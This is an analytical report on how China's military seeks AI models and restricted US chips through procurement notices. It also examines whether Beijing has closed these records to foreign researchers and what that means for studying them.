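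Some of the ways the PLA obtains language models also don't appear in notices. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools with models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which doesn't require a tender.

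### Requests for American chips

The PLA has long asked for some foreign products by name. Recorded Future's *China's PLA Unit 61419 Purchasing Foreign Antivirus Products, Likely for Exploitation* (2021) describes six documents in which a PLA unit sought English-language antivirus software from American, European and Russian companies. Chinese versions would have made more sense for ordinary use, so the unit may have been looking for weaknesses to exploit.

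McFaul and Bresnick report that the PLA made hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China. It planned to use them with DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In July 2024 another unit sought to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, which would let it use the hardware without taking delivery of it. It required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

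The largest review of such records, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by the corporate intelligence company WireScreen, covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a chip model, with the A100 appearing in 177 and the H100 in 58. One cyber unit wanted servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, awarded a contract of about $55 million for a computing cluster, more than 200 times the average AI-related award of 2023–24.

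The records do not show whether restricted chips reached the military, as The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out, so WireScreen's title overstates what they prove. The A100 total also covers years before the United States banned exports of that chip to China in October 2022, and WireScreen's announcement does not give the number of the 177 records that date from after the ban.

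University records provide firmer evidence of purchases, though they are not PLA notices. C4ADS (2026), a US research group, found contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports an October 2026 purchase by a university with close PLA ties.

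Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The company told Reuters, in a reply carried by The Jerusalem Post, that military use of restricted products was "a nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance. The requests show that some units are willing to use them anyway. Others want to avoid foreign hardware, and many of the documents McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was turning more to contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters could not confirm the shift but found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, according to Taipei Times (2025).

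### Do the requests support export controls?

McFaul and Bresnick argue that the requests strengthen the case for restricting chip exports. A critic could reply that the controls have failed, because the PLA is still asking for A100s years after the ban. The requests alone are consistent with either view, because a unit may ask for a chip that no supplier can deliver or one it knows a supplier has in stock.

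WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers, but also buyers who adapted by using shell companies or by putting Nvidia chips inside Chinese-branded servers. Export controls seem to have made chips harder and more expensive to obtain without stopping the trade. Comparing the share of tenders that failed before and after each new rule would show how much difference the controls made, but WireScreen's announcement does not include those figures.

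Sixteen H100s are enough to run a DeepSeek or Qwen model and adapt it to a task, but training a leading model takes thousands. Export controls are unlikely to stop every small purchase, so they will probably do little to prevent PLA units from running existing models. They are more likely to slow the companies that train the next ones.

The stronger part of McFaul and Bresnick's case is that slowing China's commercial AI companies should slow the PLA. These companies make China's best models, which the PLA then adopts, and many of them trained those models on American chips. But they need more than chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House Select Committee on China, concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. To the extent that this is true, Chinese companies can still improve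 their models this way despite chip controls. They are also moving some of their work to domestic chips, though a US congressional commission found that these still lag behind American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

In December 2025 the Trump administration tried a compromise, allowing companies to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence, with a certificate that the chips will not serve military purposes. In the House Select Committee on China's *NVIDIA Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army*, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calls for rigorous enforcement of the rule even if it ends H200 exports to China altogether. If the aim is to keep the PLA from benefiting at all, its requests for DeepSeek and Qwen support his view, because a commercial lab could honour the certificate and still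 release a model that the PLA downloads the next day.

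## Has China closed these records to foreign researchers, and why?

China has made many kinds of official information harder to obtain from abroad since about 2021. It is much less certain that this includes the weapons portal, because no good public source shows that foreigners lost access to it, or when.

Part of the confusion comes from treating four kinds of restriction as one. A website can show more to some classes of user than to others, it can refuse connections from other countries, and its operators can take notices down. The military can also punish suppliers for passing notices on, without changing the website itself.

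| Date | Event | Type of limit | Weapons portal affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | The portal opens with three classes of user | User class | Yes |
| January 2015 | A US outlet cannot open the portal | Foreign connection | Yes, cause unknown |
| March 2021 | Chinese forums on military affairs close | Removal | No |
| October 2022 | Anhui province's websites start to block foreigners consistently | Foreign connection | No |
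| March 2023 | A regulator tells data providers to limit overseas access to procurement documents and other records | User class | Unknown |
| April 2023 | An academic database cuts services to foreign subscribers | User class | No |
| March 2024 | A tendering agency loses its qualification for mishandling procurement material | Secrecy rule | Only as the place of the announcement |
| February 2025 | New rules restrict military information online | Secrecy rule | Unknown |
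| By February 2026 | The RFPs that CSET collected from 2023 and 2024 are no longer online | Removal or blocking | Unknown |

### Can foreigners open the weapons portal?

The only failure with a reported date occurred the day after the launch, according to *China Launches Weapons Acquisition Website*. Its cause is unknown, and a faulty link or an overloaded server would explain it as well as a block would.

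Tests of other Chinese websites show how hard such failures are to interpret. For *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tried to open all 13,508 official government websites in November 2025 through home internet connections in 14 countries and regions. About 91% loaded from Shanghai, but only 47% from the Netherlands. He estimated that about 10% of the sites deliberately blocked foreigners. Nearly 40% timed out. These were concentrated in places far from China's main internet gateways, which suggests poor networks more than policy.

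Brussee's list covers ministries down to counties but has no category for military sites, so it does not show whether the portal is accessible from abroad. Time-outs were about four times as common as deliberate blocks, however, so a Chinese official page that fails to load abroad has not necessarily been blocked.

Blocks can also be temporary. China's legislature blocked most foreign visitors from its website for three days in May 2024. Jiangxi province blocked foreigners from its provincial websites in early 2025 and later reversed the decision. Someone trying to determine when the weapons portal was closed would need to test it repeatedly from several countries and compare the results with those from a connection inside China. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

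### What happened to the old notices?

Probasco and colleagues write that the RFPs from 2023 and 2024 are "no longer accessible online". They do not say when the documents disappeared, which websites had carried them, or whether the PLA deleted them or blocked foreign readers.

Old web pages often disappear for ordinary technical reasons. *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024), a study for the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that 22% of links to Chinese policy documents stopped working within two years. Most of these links failed because the website had been redesigned or could not be reached. In only 2% of cases, the document was gone but the website still worked as before.

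If all 9,000 or so RFPs have vanished, that is far more than ordinary link rot would explain. The cause was probably something that affected whole websites, such as a redesign, a block or a rule that notices come down after the deadline. Officials worried about particular requests would presumably have removed only those.

Foreign researchers still get new notices. McFaul and Bresnick drew on PLA requests from as late as 2026, and the US House committees cited one from July of that year. Researchers therefore seem to have lost access to the archive more than to new documents, although they may be getting the new ones from data companies rather than the PLA's own websites.

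### The Wall Street Journal's account

According to Bloomberg, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported on 7 May 2023 that Beijing had restricted overseas access to data at least in part because reports by US research institutions had alarmed senior officials. The institutions included CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Fox News's summary of the article names CSET's *Silicon Twist* as a particular concern. That June 2022 report used thousands of purchasing records to trace how the PLA obtained advanced American-designed chips.

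In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told companies that supply data to restrict overseas access to several kinds of record, including procurement documents, company registrations, patents and academic journals, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's summary of the article. So Beijing did want to keep procurement records from foreigners, but these accounts do not show that the order covered the PLA's own websites.

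CSET's published reply concerned the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), an academic database. CSET said it had received notice in March of changes to its access, called the disruption "dismaying" and said its work would continue. The reply does not mention procurement notices, so it does not confirm that Beijing cut CSET off from them.

### Did foreign studies cause the restrictions?

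The *Journal*'s account is plausible, but the tightening began before most of the research it describes. Defense News (March 2021) reported that forums on Chinese military affairs had closed and several social media accounts had been suspended. A commentary from the PLA's official newspaper had just warned military enthusiasts not to become unwitting tools of foreign intelligence. CSET published its first large study of PLA notices seven months later. Reuters' *Offshore access curbed for website of Chinese province facing Taiwan* reported that Wind, a financial data provider, had blocked some offshore users since late 2022.

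Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*, write that the think-tank research helped accelerate the trend. The dates fit this claim better than the idea that the research started the trend.

The PLA's behaviour also suggests that the studies were not the main cause. It published thousands of AI-related requests in 2023 and 2024, many of them after the *Journal*'s article. If officials had mainly feared studies of PLA notices, they could have stopped posting the most revealing ones, such as the request for an "intelligent deepfake system".

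A broader worry about data seems to explain more. Brussee cites a 2018 article on the website of China's state secrets agency that argued that big data blurs the line between confidential and non-confidential information. In 2022 China's cabinet told officials to guard against leaks through "data aggregation", which fairly describes what CSET does with thousands of notices.

Brussee also suggests why the blocks are so uneven. Beijing marks local officials down for leaks but does not check whether foreigners can open their websites, so an official who blocks foreign visitors avoids a risk without hurting his career. Brussee calls the evidence for this circumstantial, and it concerns civilian officials. But an officer running a military website presumably has even less reason to care about foreign readers.

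American policy may also have contributed. In *China's Thickening Information Fog*, Victor (2024), a former senior China analyst at the US Department of Defense, notes that Beijing limited information on science and technology at about the time Washington expanded its export controls. Victor describes a spiral in which each side responds to the other's restrictions with its own.

### The tendering agency that used WeChat

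Some of the tightening had more to do with discipline inside the procurement system. In the March 2024 case announced on the weapons portal, the disqualified agency was China Far East International Tendering Company. According to Global Times, the company had forwarded a large amount of procurement announcement material through WeChat and internet email, and had stored many classified documents on computers not approved for them. Military units had to cancel any services that the company had not yet begun and suspend the rest.

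The disqualification was a serious loss for both the company and the military. South China Morning Post's *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets* reports that the company had been buying for the Strategic Support Force, which then ran the PLA's space and cyber operations. By its own account, the company was among the top ten bidding agencies for classified military projects in 2017.

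Tendering agencies pass on notices as part of their job, so this was probably an offence because of how the material was sent and because it was secret. Neither news report mentions foreign researchers. A leak can also help a Chinese company win a bid unfairly, which an army would want to prevent even if no foreigner read its tenders.

Such cases can still reduce what foreigners see, because a frightened agency circulates fewer copies. The rules of February 2025 may have a similar effect. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) describes them as a ban on spreading military secrets, defence-industry secrets and other undisclosed information online. For example, the owner of a commercial website that republishes tenders may decide not to risk posting a notice about radar parts.

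### How to advertise to suppliers but not to foreigners

The PLA cannot easily hide its needs from foreigners without also hiding them from suppliers. About 1,560 organisations won the AI-related awards of 2023 and 2024 alone, and many others presumably read the notices without winning. Notices shared with thousands of companies would not stay secret for long. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes such specific requests at least partly to reach commercial vendors that its usual suppliers cannot match.

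The PLA can limit the harm from disclosure by publishing only part of a requirement. In some contracts from 2020, it replaced words with Xs. In July 2025, the National University of Defense Technology published *软件开发服务项目需求参数公示*, a notice for a software contract that lists the functions of a new system for managing graduate students. The winning bidder receives the detailed coding standards only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

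This works well for a student database but less well when the requirement itself is sensitive, since a company cannot offer to detect submarines unless someone tells it the navy wants to detect them. The PLA could show such requests only to certified users, but then it would lose many of the newcomers the portal was meant to attract.

Blocking foreign connections harms the PLA much less than ending publication would, because nearly all its bidders are in China. Taking notices down after their deadlines also does much less harm, though it makes it harder for outsiders to spot a suspicious run of awards to one company. These measures would mostly stop academics, journalists and think tanks, since a determined intelligence service could obtain a copy inside China. If the PLA wants to keep its civilian suppliers and lose its foreign readers, it is more likely to use these measures than to stop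 publishing.

### What researchers can no longer check

CSET released the 343 AI-related contracts it used in its study of 2020 procurement. *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* includes the Chinese text of each notice, its date and, for some, a project number. Readers can judge for themselves whether, for example, an "intelligent" alarm should count as AI. But CSET removed the passages that revealed the data's source before releasing it, so readers cannot use the release to link the contracts to the weapons portal.

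CSET has published less for the RFPs of 2023 and 2024. Probasco and colleagues give no citations, partly because they consider the documents sensitive, and they invite readers with questions to contact them. McFaul and Bresnick often give the month of a request, and in one case the province, but they don't cite the document. Readers therefore cannot tell whether "intelligent attack" is a fair translation, or whether the rest of the notice makes the request look more or less alarming.

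As the PLA removes procurement notices, researchers depend more on saved copies and on companies that collect records. Recorded Future (2023) built its own set of PLA and defence-industry procurement records for a study, and WireScreen did the same for its work on chips.

Private collections of these records are also harder to judge than a public website. Collectors tend to save what interests them, so they may keep a request for drones and ignore one for canteen equipment. Such a collection can show that the PLA asked for drones, but not what share of its requests were for drones. Fedasiuk and colleagues could calculate AI's share of public awards in 2020 only because they also had the awards unrelated to AI. A company may also change how it collects records without telling its customers, so an apparent rise in demand could simply mean that the company collected more records.

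A public archive would solve part of this problem. Victor recommends that US analysts archive Chinese material methodically. Morris wants the US government to revive its public translation service for foreign news and military texts, perhaps at the Library of Congress. Either project could include procurement notices, though Beijing could then see exactly which ones Americans had saved.

### Does publishing findings destroy the source?

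In 2023 some China analysts criticised two Washington think tanks for citing Chinese sources that Beijing then restricted. Victor suggests that US intelligence agencies should protect fragile public sources the way they protect secret ones, but says few China scholars want to change how they cite their evidence.

Others see little point in holding back. In The China Project's article *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*, Mark Witzke of the research firm Rhodium Group said that someone will eventually use any open data. CSET's Tessa Baker warned in the same article that losing access could lead to "exaggerated perceptions" of China's technology based on hearsay, which would also be bad for Beijing.

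PLA notices give the critics only limited support, since the PLA was still publishing AI-related requests in 2026, more than four years after CSET's first large study of its contracts. The stronger complaint is that if research on the Chinese military did hasten the limits on CNKI, some of the harm fell on foreign scholars of Chinese law, medicine and history, who had no say in what the think tanks published.

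Leaving out citations also does little to protect the source, because the PLA can search its own records for any request that CSET quotes. The omission hides far more from other researchers. CSET has a better case for concealing which website or company supplied the documents, since that may protect a way of getting them that still works. It could still let independent reviewers read a random sample of the original notices.
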